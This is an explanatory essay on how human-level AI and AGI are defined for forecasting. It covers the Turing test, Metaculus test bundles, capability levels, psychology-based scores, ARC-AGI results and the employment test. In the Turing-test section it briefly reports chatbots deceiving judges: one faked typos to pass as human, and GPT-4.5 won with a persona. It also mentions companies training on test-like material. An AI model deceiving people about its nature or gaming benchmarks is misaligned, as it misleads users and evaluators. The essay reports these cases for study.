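# Defining human-level AI: benchmarks, analogies and assumptions about computing hardware

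## What does "human-level AI" mean, and why does a forecast need a definition?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly everything a human can do, within some stated range of tasks. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. Researchers, companies and governments now plan around estimates of when such systems will arrive. The related term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that is competent across a wide range of tasks. Many people treat the two terms as synonyms, and neither has an agreed definition.

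A forecast is a claim that some event will happen by some date, usually with a probability. To check it, people have to agree on what counts as the event, which is easy for an eclipse but harder for human-level AI. Suppose an AI system writes software better than most professionals, cannot cook a meal, and costs more per hour than the people it would replace. Two observers can agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived, because one has only office work in mind and the other means everything people do.

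In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, notes in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), the journalist George Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI came years ago with the first large language models. Musser also spoke to Ben Goertzel, the researcher who popularised the term, who had been using Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. These people could agree on every test score and still disagree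 about whether AGI has arrived.

The same person's forecast can shift by years depending on which definition they use. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, up to developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. When forecasts from people who define "AGI" differently are pooled, the dates will vary partly because the definitions do.

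The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, writing in 2026, attributes the disagreement over definitions to uneven progress. If AI had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it would have met the competing definitions at about the same time, and their differences would hardly have mattered. Instead, AI systems became very good at some things while staying poor at others. Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud that gives a usable direction from far away, but today's systems are inside it, past some people's definitions and well short of others'. The essay *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It’s Near* makes the same point with a holiday in New York, which is a clear enough plan until the travellers are standing in Times Square. It also infers from the disagreement that AGI must be close. That seems too quick, because people would disagree just as much if the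 definitions covered a very wide range of abilities and today's systems met only the least demanding ones.

A forecast of human-level AI needs a definition because whether it comes true depends on where the boundary is drawn. Not every claim about a vague concept needs one. John McCarthy, who helped found the field in the 1950s, thought it a waste of time to define an inherently approximate concept precisely. *From Here to Human-Level AI* gives the example of Mount Everest. For many rocks there is no fact about whether they belong to the mountain, yet Hillary and Tenzing plainly climbed it in 1953, wherever one draws its edge. McCarthy was discussing how programs should represent common sense, but the example applies to claims about AI too. "No human-level AI existed in 1960" is true wherever one draws the boundary, while the truth of "Human-level AI exists in 2026" depends on the definition.

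### Five ambiguities

AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies AI forecasting, starts by defining human-level AI as AI that can reproduce "everything a human can do, approximately" and lists what a more careful definition would have to specify.

- Which human traits count? Hardly anyone requires the machine to look like a person. A common requirement is the economically valuable skills, but some people mean much less, such as a program that can do AI research as well as a human researcher.
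- What counts as reproducing what a human does? Suppose AI replaces every hairdresser and gives haircuts that are slightly worse in some respects and very cheap.
- How much of human behaviour must the machine cover? If a few diners insist on human waiters, AI has not fully taken over the job of waiter, though little else about the world would differ.
- What may it cost to run? A system that does everything one person does, for ten billion dollars a year, is human-level on one reading and of no interest to an employer.
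- Under what conditions must it be available? A laboratory might know how to build the system without having built it, or might have built one that nobody can buy.

The haircuts are the hardest of these. If a slightly worse haircut fails the test, AI could put every human out of work without being human-level. If it passes, someone has to decide how much worse is acceptable. Letting the customer decide doesn't help, because many machines already make things that buyers prefer to the handmade version, and nobody calls those machines human-level AI.

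Availability is easier to settle, and writers on the subject mostly agree that a definition should not require deployment. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that compares nine definitions of AGI, argue for judging what a system could do, not whether anyone has deployed it. Law, ethics and custom can keep a capable system out of use for years, so a definition that required deployment would depend on those as well. Respondents to the surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts describes are likewise told to "think feasibility, not adoption". They are also told to ignore aspects of a task where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and this would also exclude diners' preference for a human waiter.

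Morris and colleagues ask which people AI should be compared with, a question missing from AI Impacts' list. An average adult, an average professional and the best person alive are very different standards. No human meets the last standard if it is applied to every task at once.

### Why the first human-level machine would be superhuman

Suppose human-level means at least as good as a person at every skill on some list. Let $t_i$ be the year in which machines reach the human standard on skill $i$. The date of human-level AI is then

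$$T = \max(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n),$$

the year in which the slowest skill gets there. Say machines match people at arithmetic in year 0, at translation in year 60 and at cooking in year 90. Human-level AI arrives in year 90, by which time translation has had thirty years to improve beyond the human standard and arithmetic ninety. AI Impacts draws the conclusion that such a machine may seem "very super-human" when it first qualifies. The argument does assume that skills mature at different times and keep improving after they pass people, but the record so far fits both assumptions. Pocket calculators outdid everyone at arithmetic decades before any program could write a passable essay.

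The formula also shows that adding a skill to the list can delay the date but never bring it forward. A forecaster who lists everything humans do is therefore forecasting a late and extreme milestone. Much of what people care about, such as lost jobs or faster research, depends on particular skills and could come well before $T$. AI Impacts warns that predictions about human-level AI may start to come true before any machine technically qualifies.

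There is also reason to expect an overshoot from a machine whose skills exactly match a person's. The physicist Mark Gubrud (1997) pointed out in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that a computer able to reason through a problem would do so without tiring, with immediate access to databases and fast calculation, and that its owners could copy it without schooling each copy for twenty years. He concluded that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability. He expected AI to develop through unfamiliar forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

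A looser standard would require only that a machine be competitive with a human overall, better at some things and worse at others. Someone would then have to decide how much brilliance at chemistry makes up for being unable to plan a week. Market price is the obvious common measure, but AI Impacts observes that companies already pay more for some machines than they would for a person, and in that sense a microscope might be superhuman. A machine can be worth as much as a person without having the traits that made people interested in human-level AI, such as agency, superior thinking or a tendency to push humans out of work. Any other weighting of skills would exclude the microscope only by building in someone's view of which skills matter. For this reason, AI Impacts keeps the strict standard, even though it overshoots human level.

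### Where the terms come from

McCarthy traced the first scientific discussion of human-level machine intelligence to a lecture Alan Turing gave in 1947. In slides from a later talk, McCarthy (2004) recalled that all the early AI researchers aimed for human-level intelligence, and that AI as an industrial technology with limited aims came along only in the 1970s. He disliked the change and complained that researchers had redefined AI to leave humans parts of the task that a human-level program would have to do.

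The term "AGI" was coined later, on two occasions. The earliest known use is in Gubrud's 1997 paper on arms races, which defines advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that are usable wherever industrial or military operations would otherwise need a human intelligence. AI researchers did not notice it. Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* dates the second coinage to "2002 or so", while Morris and colleagues put it in 2001. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for something better, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel objected to the existing term, "strong AI", because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak and because philosophers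 already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds.

The new term marked a contrast with "narrow" AI, such as chess programs and fraud detectors, which each did one job. In the Scientific American article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, described the term as an attempt to get back to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, remembered it as a pejorative aimed at everybody else's research. Neither use required a threshold, since people in 2002 could see that a chess program was not AGI without knowing exactly where AGI began. Forecasters later took this term for a research direction and used it to name an endpoint.

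Some researchers still have a preference between "AGI" and "human-level AI". Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence is totally general but is content with "AGI", and Goertzel (2007) disliked "human level intelligence". In a 2022 post reproduced in *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a chronological collection, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wanted to replace "AGI" with "human-level AI", arguing that human intelligence is itself very specialised.

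### Two families of definition

Most attempts to define human-level AI take one of two forms. A benchmark definition counts a system as human-level when it performs at a stated level on stated tasks, such as exam questions, tests of mental abilities or paid jobs. In 2005, for instance, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" that measures progress by the fraction of human jobs machines can perform acceptably.

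A definition by analogy identifies its target by comparison with something familiar, in the form "it is to B as C is to D". In 2016, the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He meant this to include systems that lack many human abilities, so a machine could be transformative and still fail every version of Nilsson's test.

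Definitions often combine an analogy with a benchmark. Gubrud's definition requires a machine that rivals the brain in complexity and speed (an analogy) and can take the place of people across industrial and military work (a benchmark). Morris and colleagues object to the comparison with the brain because current AI systems succeed without learning the way humans do. Gubrud himself allowed that the systems need not be modelled on the brain.

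Both kinds of definition also rest on assumptions about hardware, which are often unstated. Any limit on running cost assumes a machine with a price, and "as fast as the brain" assumes a way to compare the speed of very different devices. Whether a definition should assume the computers of its own day is a separate question from whether it uses a benchmark or an analogy.

### Turing machines and universal machines

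The mathematical theory of computing defines generality without reference to people or any particular hardware. In 1936 Turing described an idealised device for step-by-step calculation, modelled on a human clerk working with pencil and paper. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite list of rules. Each rule specifies, for the symbol just read, which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and whether to carry on or stop.

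Three rules are enough to add one to a number in binary notation. The head starts on the rightmost digit.

| Symbol under the head | Symbol the machine writes | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | moves one square left and applies the rules again |
| 0 | 1 | stops |
| blank | 1 | stops |

The tape starts with 1011, which is eleven in binary. The machine changes the last 1 to 0 and moves left, changes the next 1 to 0 and moves left, then changes the next 0 to 1 and stops. The tape now reads 1100, which is twelve. Harder tasks need more rules and a finite set of internal "states", so that the machine can handle the same symbol differently at different stages.

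This machine can only add one. Turing proved that a single "universal" machine, with one fixed list of rules, can do the work of all the others. Suppose its tape holds the table above, written in some code, followed by 1011. The universal machine finds the current digit of the number, looks up the matching row of the coded table, makes the change given there, moves its place-marker, and repeats until it comes to "stops". It also ends with 1100. If the coded table is replaced with one that subtracts, the same machine subtracts, with no change to its own rules. Ordinary computers work on this principle, with fixed circuits and a program in memory, and are universal except that their memory is finite.

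Universality describes which calculations a machine can carry out, given the right program and enough time and tape. It doesn't specify how fast the machine runs or where the program comes from. A 1985 home computer was universal in this sense, apart from its limited memory, but nobody would have called it human-level AI. People use "general" in AGI to mean something closer to the ability to pick up new tasks without someone supplying a program for each.

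Turing moved quickly from the generality of machines to a comparison with human workers. In his 1947 lecture, quoted in *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, he recalled his machine with its infinite tape and called it "sufficiently general". He also gave a rule of thumb that the ACE, an electronic computer he had designed, could do any job of a "human computer", meaning a person employed to calculate, in one ten-thousandth of the time. This rule already specifies a kind of worker, a range of tasks and a speed.

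## How have tests and batteries of abilities been used to define it?

### The imitation game

Three years after that lecture, in the paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he considered meaningless, with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who questions them by typed messages and tries to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked what would happen if a machine of a permitted kind took the man's part. Most later writers have simplified the game to the version called the Turing test, in which the interrogator questions a machine and a person and tries to pick out the person.

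Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly. The machine would then fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time. Interrogators who could not tell the machine from the person at all would be guessing, so the machine would fool them half the time. People have often used the 30% figure as a pass mark, though Turing gave it as a prediction.

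In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) tried a simpler two-player version of the Turing test. Each participant talked for five minutes with either a person or a program, then judged which it was. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time, and actual humans only 67% of the time.

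In 2025 the same two researchers, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, ran a three-player version much closer to Turing's. Each interrogator held two text conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with an AI system, and then chose which was the person. In total, 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online recruitment site played 1,023 games. The researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Interrogators picked it as the human in 73% of its games. They picked GPT-4.5 in 36% of games when it had no character to play, and ELIZA in 23%.

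Even without the character, GPT-4.5 did better than Turing had predicted. But adding the character roughly doubled the same model's win rate, so most of the difference between losing and winning came from manner. This fits Jones and Bergen's two-player experiment, which found that style and social cues mattered more than intelligence as people usually think of it.

Long before any machine passed the imitation game, Hayes and Ford objected to its design in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995). Psychology students learn early never to run an experiment that succeeds by detecting nothing, yet a machine passes the game when the interrogator finds no difference between it and a person. The machine may be intelligent, or the interrogator may have failed to ask the questions that would have revealed a difference. To know which, someone has to decide what those questions are, an argument Turing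 had hoped to avoid.

The 2025 result does not fit this objection well, because 73% is not a null result. Interrogators could tell GPT-4.5 from people to some extent, but were wrong about which was which. The experiment detected a difference between how GPT-4.5 and the human participants chatted, and also a mistaken idea of what humans sound like. Hayes and Ford had described a small case of this at the Loebner competition, a contest for chatbots, where some judges rated a woman as a machine because she wrote long, well-organised paragraphs of information. The other half of their objection still applies, because nobody knows how the games would have gone with different questions.

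They also complained that the game gives no measure of partial progress, because a player who is unconvincing in a tenth of what they say will nearly always lose, and that it rewards deception. One Loebner winner deliberately mistyped words and then corrected them at human typing speed, and a machine that is very good at arithmetic has to hide this. A system that could do all human work would fail if it sounded like a machine, though one that can only chat may pass. Morris and colleagues conclude that the test is not enough to identify AGI, given that language models already pass some versions of it.

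An advantage of the game is that the interrogator can ask about anything and follow up on weak answers, while exam writers have to choose their questions in advance. Five minutes of small talk makes little use of this freedom, and forecasters who wanted a stricter test began by making the game longer.

### Bundling several tests

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, needed a definition of AGI that its administrators could check. Two of its questions therefore require a single system to pass all of several tests.

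The easier one concerns "weakly general" AI and has four parts. The system must pass the kind of Turing test required for the Loebner competition's silver prize, and score 90% on a test that requires common sense to work out what pronouns refer to. It must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using images of the pages. It must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

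The harder one is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*. According to Manifold's copy of the question, on a prediction market, the system must do the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who ask difficult questions intended to expose it;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions, if someone supplies the robotic hardware;
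- answer at least 90% of questions correctly, on average, in a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer to each.

The system must also be "unified", which means integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its exam answers or report its progress on the car. This requirement is meant to rule out four specialised programs presented as one system.

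A bundle of tests is harder to pass by a trick than any single test, because a trick that works in conversation will not put a model car together. Suppose a system that is not general has a 30% chance of passing each test by some shortcut. If the shortcuts are independent, its chance of passing all four is $0.3^4$, or less than 1%. The real protection is weaker, since the same extra training could help with both the exam and the programming problems. Bundling also has the drawback of any list of skills, which is that the date of success depends on the slowest one. Someone who cares only about office work may therefore have to wait until a robot can assemble the model car.

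Small changes in wording can also affect which systems pass. In Manifold's copy, the system must score at least 75% in every exam subject as well as 90% on average. In Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which preserves the Metaculus page as it stood in March 2026, the 90% average is enough. With four options per question, random guessing scores about 25%, so a system with perfect scores in 50 subjects and no knowledge of the other seven could guess at those and average 90.8%. It would pass under the Metaculus wording but fail under Manifold's.

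Neither question has resolved. isinlor (2020), a Metaculus user, wrote a separate question about AI competence on the same exam, which resolved on 20 June 2025. The Metaculus forecasters' estimate for the full bundle moved from September 2032 in March 2026 to 15 April 2030 by early December. Between those dates, Metaculus listed an estimate of 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI.

One of the four criteria in the question about weakly general AI is passing a Turing test equivalent to the Loebner Silver Prize. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* points out that nobody runs the Loebner competition any more, so someone will have to decide what counts as equivalent. The post predicts that this will be the hardest criterion to meet, because it is the only one in which people are trying to make the system fail. A later Metaculus question deals only with the Turing test and is more precise.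 The judges and the human players must all be experts on how AI systems fail, and the AI passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least a fifth of the human players. Specifying who the judges are answers part of Hayes and Ford's objection, although better judges might still catch a machine that passes.

The harder question can also be settled without running all four tests, either by a credible statement from the developers that their system could pass or by a majority vote of a committee of the question's author and two AI experts. The criteria are much more definite than "human-level AI", but the verdict may still depend on whether people trust a company's announcement.

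### How good, and at how many things?

A bundle of tests gives a yes-or-no answer. Morris and colleagues wanted a scale instead, like the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. They rate systems separately on performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). Stockfish, for example, plays chess better than any human but is not general at all, while the chatbots of 2023 were general but often mediocre. The examples below are from Morris and colleagues, as of September 2023.

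| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
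| 5. Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

"Levels of AGI" rates a general system at the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though the system may do better on some. In 2023 the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so the paper rated them Emerging overall. It suggests that "Competent AGI" is the level closest to most earlier definitions of AGI.

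The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of adults who are fluent in English. This makes Competent AGI more demanding than it sounds when the tasks require specialist skills. A system tested on translating Finnish, preparing tax returns and writing software has to match the median translator, accountant and programmer, which no ordinary adult can do. If the tasks are ones that every adult does, the same level describes a fairly ordinary person.

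So a great deal depends on the list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues don't supply one. They say it should include tasks that people value in real life, even if these are hard to score automatically, and tests of whether a system can learn new skills and recognize when to ask for help. They don't require physical tasks. They consider it an open research question how many of the tasks a system must pass and whether any are compulsory. They expect the required proportion to be very high but below 100%, because individual people are generally intelligent and still can't do everything.

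### Adding up the parts of human intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies a list of abilities. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and takes its account of cognition from psychology. Hendrycks also helped to create the exam and the programming benchmark in the Metaculus question.

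The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory sorts human mental abilities into broad groups and many narrower ones. It rests on a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test also tend to do well on others, the method groups those tests as measures of one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from the theory and made each worth 10% of a total score, where 100% signifies AGI.

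| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | find a warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
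| Long-term memory storage | recall a conversation from yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil, and don't invent facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | transcribe speech, repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | react to a signal, copy out text | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, language and mathematics, and 28 of the other 70. Neither model could store anything new for the long term. They could work with text they were given, but couldn't learn somebody's preferences and apply them unprompted days later.

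Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, with examples, instead of a fixed set of questions. Anyone can run the tests by hand with the best materials available at the time. A developer therefore cannot get a high score just by training on a published dataset. But the authors accept that different graders may give different scores.

The total is a weighted average,

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i s_i, \qquad w_i = 0.1,$$

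where $s_i$ is the fraction of the available points that the system earns for ability $i$. Compare two imaginary systems.

| | Nine abilities | Long-term memory storage | Total | Lowest ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% each | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| System B | 100% each | 0% | 90% | 0% |

System A is slightly below the standard in every ability. System B starts each morning with no memory of the day before, so it can never get to know a client or learn from last week's mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues use the second case to warn that their total score can mislead, and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores alongside it.

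The total also depends on the weights, and the authors say that other weights could be reasonable. If knowledge, language and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would score 74%. If memory storage instead counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest, GPT-5 would score 44%.

None of this affects a score of 100%, which requires full marks for every ability whatever the weights. Lower scores are harder to interpret. A score of 57% doesn't necessarily mean that a system is more than halfway to AGI, and 90% may not be close enough to count, because the last ten points might take only months or might be the one ability that nobody knows how to build. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which suggests that the lowest ability score is a better guide than the average. But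 the lowest score was zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it doesn't show what improved between them. The full profile of scores is more informative than either the average or the lowest score.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a second Google DeepMind framework, makes the profile the main result. It also has ten headings, though a different set: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition.

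Apart from gaps in coverage, Burnell and colleagues' main criticism of earlier efforts is that they lack solid comparisons with people. Hendrycks and colleagues describe what a well-educated adult can do, but Burnell and colleagues propose measuring it by testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. These adults would get the same tasks, instructions and tools as the AI system. For each faculty, the system's score would be the percentage of people it outperforms. The tasks should be private, so that no system has trained on them, and an outside body should audit both the tasks and the results. The paper illustrates the method with three hypothetical systems and doesn't rate a real one.

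One of the hypothetical systems beats the median person on all ten faculties. Few humans would manage this, although it may sound average. Someone picked at random has an even chance of beating the median on any one faculty, so if the ten were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would beat it on all of them. Mental abilities tend to go together, so the true figure is higher, though it must be well under half. The strictest profile in the paper, the 99th percentile on everything, would exclude almost everybody. Even for a system that meets it, the paper calls for further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions, since no sample captures the full range of what people can do.

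### Learning as the thing to measure

A system can be very skilled because it learns quickly, or because its developers trained it for a long time on the task in question. François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC tests, argued in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that only quick learning counts as intelligence. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. If two programs play chess equally well, one after a hundred practice games and the other after ten million, a test of chess skill would rank them equally. On Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent, and it would probably be better at learning a game new to both.

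Chollet's definition leads to a standard for AGI, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs a series of tests meant to measure how far AI still is from that standard. The first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. In March 2026 ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. The player has to explore and work out the rules and the goal.

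To set a human standard, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. People can solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. This is a slightly tougher standard than the median person, because it excludes people who never finished the level. Counting actions measures how much experience with the game a player needed, which is closer to Chollet's definition than counting correct answers.

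When the test came out, every leading AI system scored below 1%. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% in one that let it keep its earlier reasoning between steps. In the second set-up, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games. By November, three companies had models at 97% or above, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 100%.

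ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it points out that the games, unlike much of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. Its definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, and the games test only a small share of those skills.

"As efficiently" is also open to interpretation. Astra's 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have bought nearly 1,500 attempts, many more than the number of games in the benchmark. The foundation also estimates that the electricity needed to match a participant's brain power would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Astra used actions more efficiently than people did, but it was much more expensive. Actions are the relevant measure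 if efficiency is about experience, as in Chollet's definition, but an employer would care about the cost.

### Who chooses the tasks?

The most general criticism of benchmark definitions is that the choice of tasks determines the verdict. For example, GPT-5 scores 44% or 74%, depending on the weights. The ARC tests provide another example, which needs no made-up numbers. All three tests come from the same foundation and share a purpose, yet ARC Prize's *Results* gives these scores for six models from October and November 2026.

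| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |

Inkling 2 Small scores two points below the best models in the world on ARC-AGI-1 but can do almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3. A definition of human-level AI based on ARC-AGI-1 would now include several models that cannot learn a simple game.

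Scores also depend on how the test is set up, which may explain part of that gap. Testers run a model inside a "harness", software that gives it the task and controls what it remembers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI reran the test with a harness that kept the reasoning, and argued that benchmarks always measure a model together with the technology around it. ARC Prize replied that comparisons are only fair if every company's model is treated the same way. It has since decided to publish both kinds of result.

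This dispute reflects a disagreement about what should count as having an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues distrust workarounds. A model with a huge amount of text in its context window can seem to have a long-term memory, and one that searches the web can seem to know things, and they think this creates a brittle illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools. They admit that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator, so they would give the human participants tools too.

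Burnell and colleagues seem to have the better approach for forecasting what AI will be able to do, because a workaround that always works is as useful as the ability it replaces. Hendrycks and colleagues have a practical reason to doubt that these workarounds always work, because they expect large amounts of text to be a poor substitute for memory in tasks that build up context over days or weeks. But if they are right, a test made of such tasks would reveal the weakness without needing a rule about how the system may remember.

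One reply to the task-selection criticism is that the list need not be arbitrary, because psychology provides one. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory was not designed to favour or disadvantage language models, but it was derived from differences between people. An ability that all healthy adults share to the same degree does not show up in that kind of data, however important it is. Abilities that go together in people also may not go together in machines. A pocket calculator, for example, can do arithmetic but cannot hold a conversation. Morris and colleagues therefore want researchers to check that psychological tests are suitable for machines before using them. Psychology has also not produced one agreed list. Hendrycks and colleagues give mathematics and speed a tenth of the score each. Burnell and colleagues give neither a heading of its own among their ten, and they exclude speed from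 all ten, partly because it depends on hardware.

Another reply, from Morris and colleagues, is a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Testers can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding things that people can typically do and the system can't. If they try enough times without success, the system counts as general for practical purposes, since any tasks it still can't do are likely to be too unusual to matter. This is a sensible way to study AI systems, but it is awkward for forecasting, because a question that has to resolve by a certain date needs someone to decide when the testers have tried hard enough.

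In the adversarial Turing test, the judges choose the tasks during the conversation instead of using a fixed list, so developers cannot prepare for them in advance. The result again depends on the judges' skill.

### What a perfect score is worth

A system may get a top score on even a well-chosen test without having the ability the test was supposed to measure. Companies sometimes train on material very similar to the test questions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions to see whether the score holds up, and private questions serve the same purpose. The test may also have an easier solution than its designers imagined.

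How much a pass should change anyone's mind depends on how often systems that are not general would pass too. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system is general, and that a general system would pass a certain test 95% of the time. If systems that aren't general pass it 40% of the time, a pass raises the 20% to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.4} \approx 37\%.$$

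If they pass it only 5% of the time, the same calculation gives 83%. ARC-AGI-1 now looks like the weaker kind of test, because some models get nearly perfect scores on it but fail ARC-AGI-3. Nobody knows yet which kind ARC-AGI-3 is.

Perfect scores are still evidence that the gap between AI and humans has narrowed. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the creators of ARC-AGI-3 took the scores below 1% as a sign of how far AI was from human-like adaptability. If those low scores were evidence of a large gap, the high scores that followed within eight months must be evidence of a smaller one. They are better evidence than a pass on a randomly chosen test, because the designers were looking for something that AI systems could not do. If capable people keep looking for tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI, and find fewer and fewer, it becomes harder to argue that the tests are unrepresentative.

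The tests are consistently unrepresentative, though, because researchers need tasks that are short, affordable and possible to score. Participants in the ARC-AGI-3 study worked in 90-minute sessions, and the longest Turing test in the Metaculus questions takes two hours. A system that loses track of a project after three weeks, or that cannot cope when nobody has told it the goal, could do well on nearly everything described here. Burnell and colleagues say that tests of cognitive faculties are no substitute for trying a system on the work it is supposed to do, and that researchers still have to find out how a weakness in any one faculty affects performance in the real world.

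## How do definitions based on paid work operate, and how much does the wording move the forecast?

The most direct way to test whether a machine can do people's work is to give it that work. Paid jobs are a convenient list of tasks because employers have already decided what each job involves, how well someone has to do it and what it is worth.

### The employment test

Nilsson suggested his employment test as a replacement for Turing's. His lecture slides list jobs such as meeting planner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. A program without a body could not do some of these. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), from an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, treats the employment test as more demanding than two other practical tests. In one, a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the other,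 which Goertzel suggested, a robot has to enrol at a university, take classes as human students do and earn a degree. Earning a degree would show that the robot can learn, but perhaps not that it can safely do physical work such as roofing.

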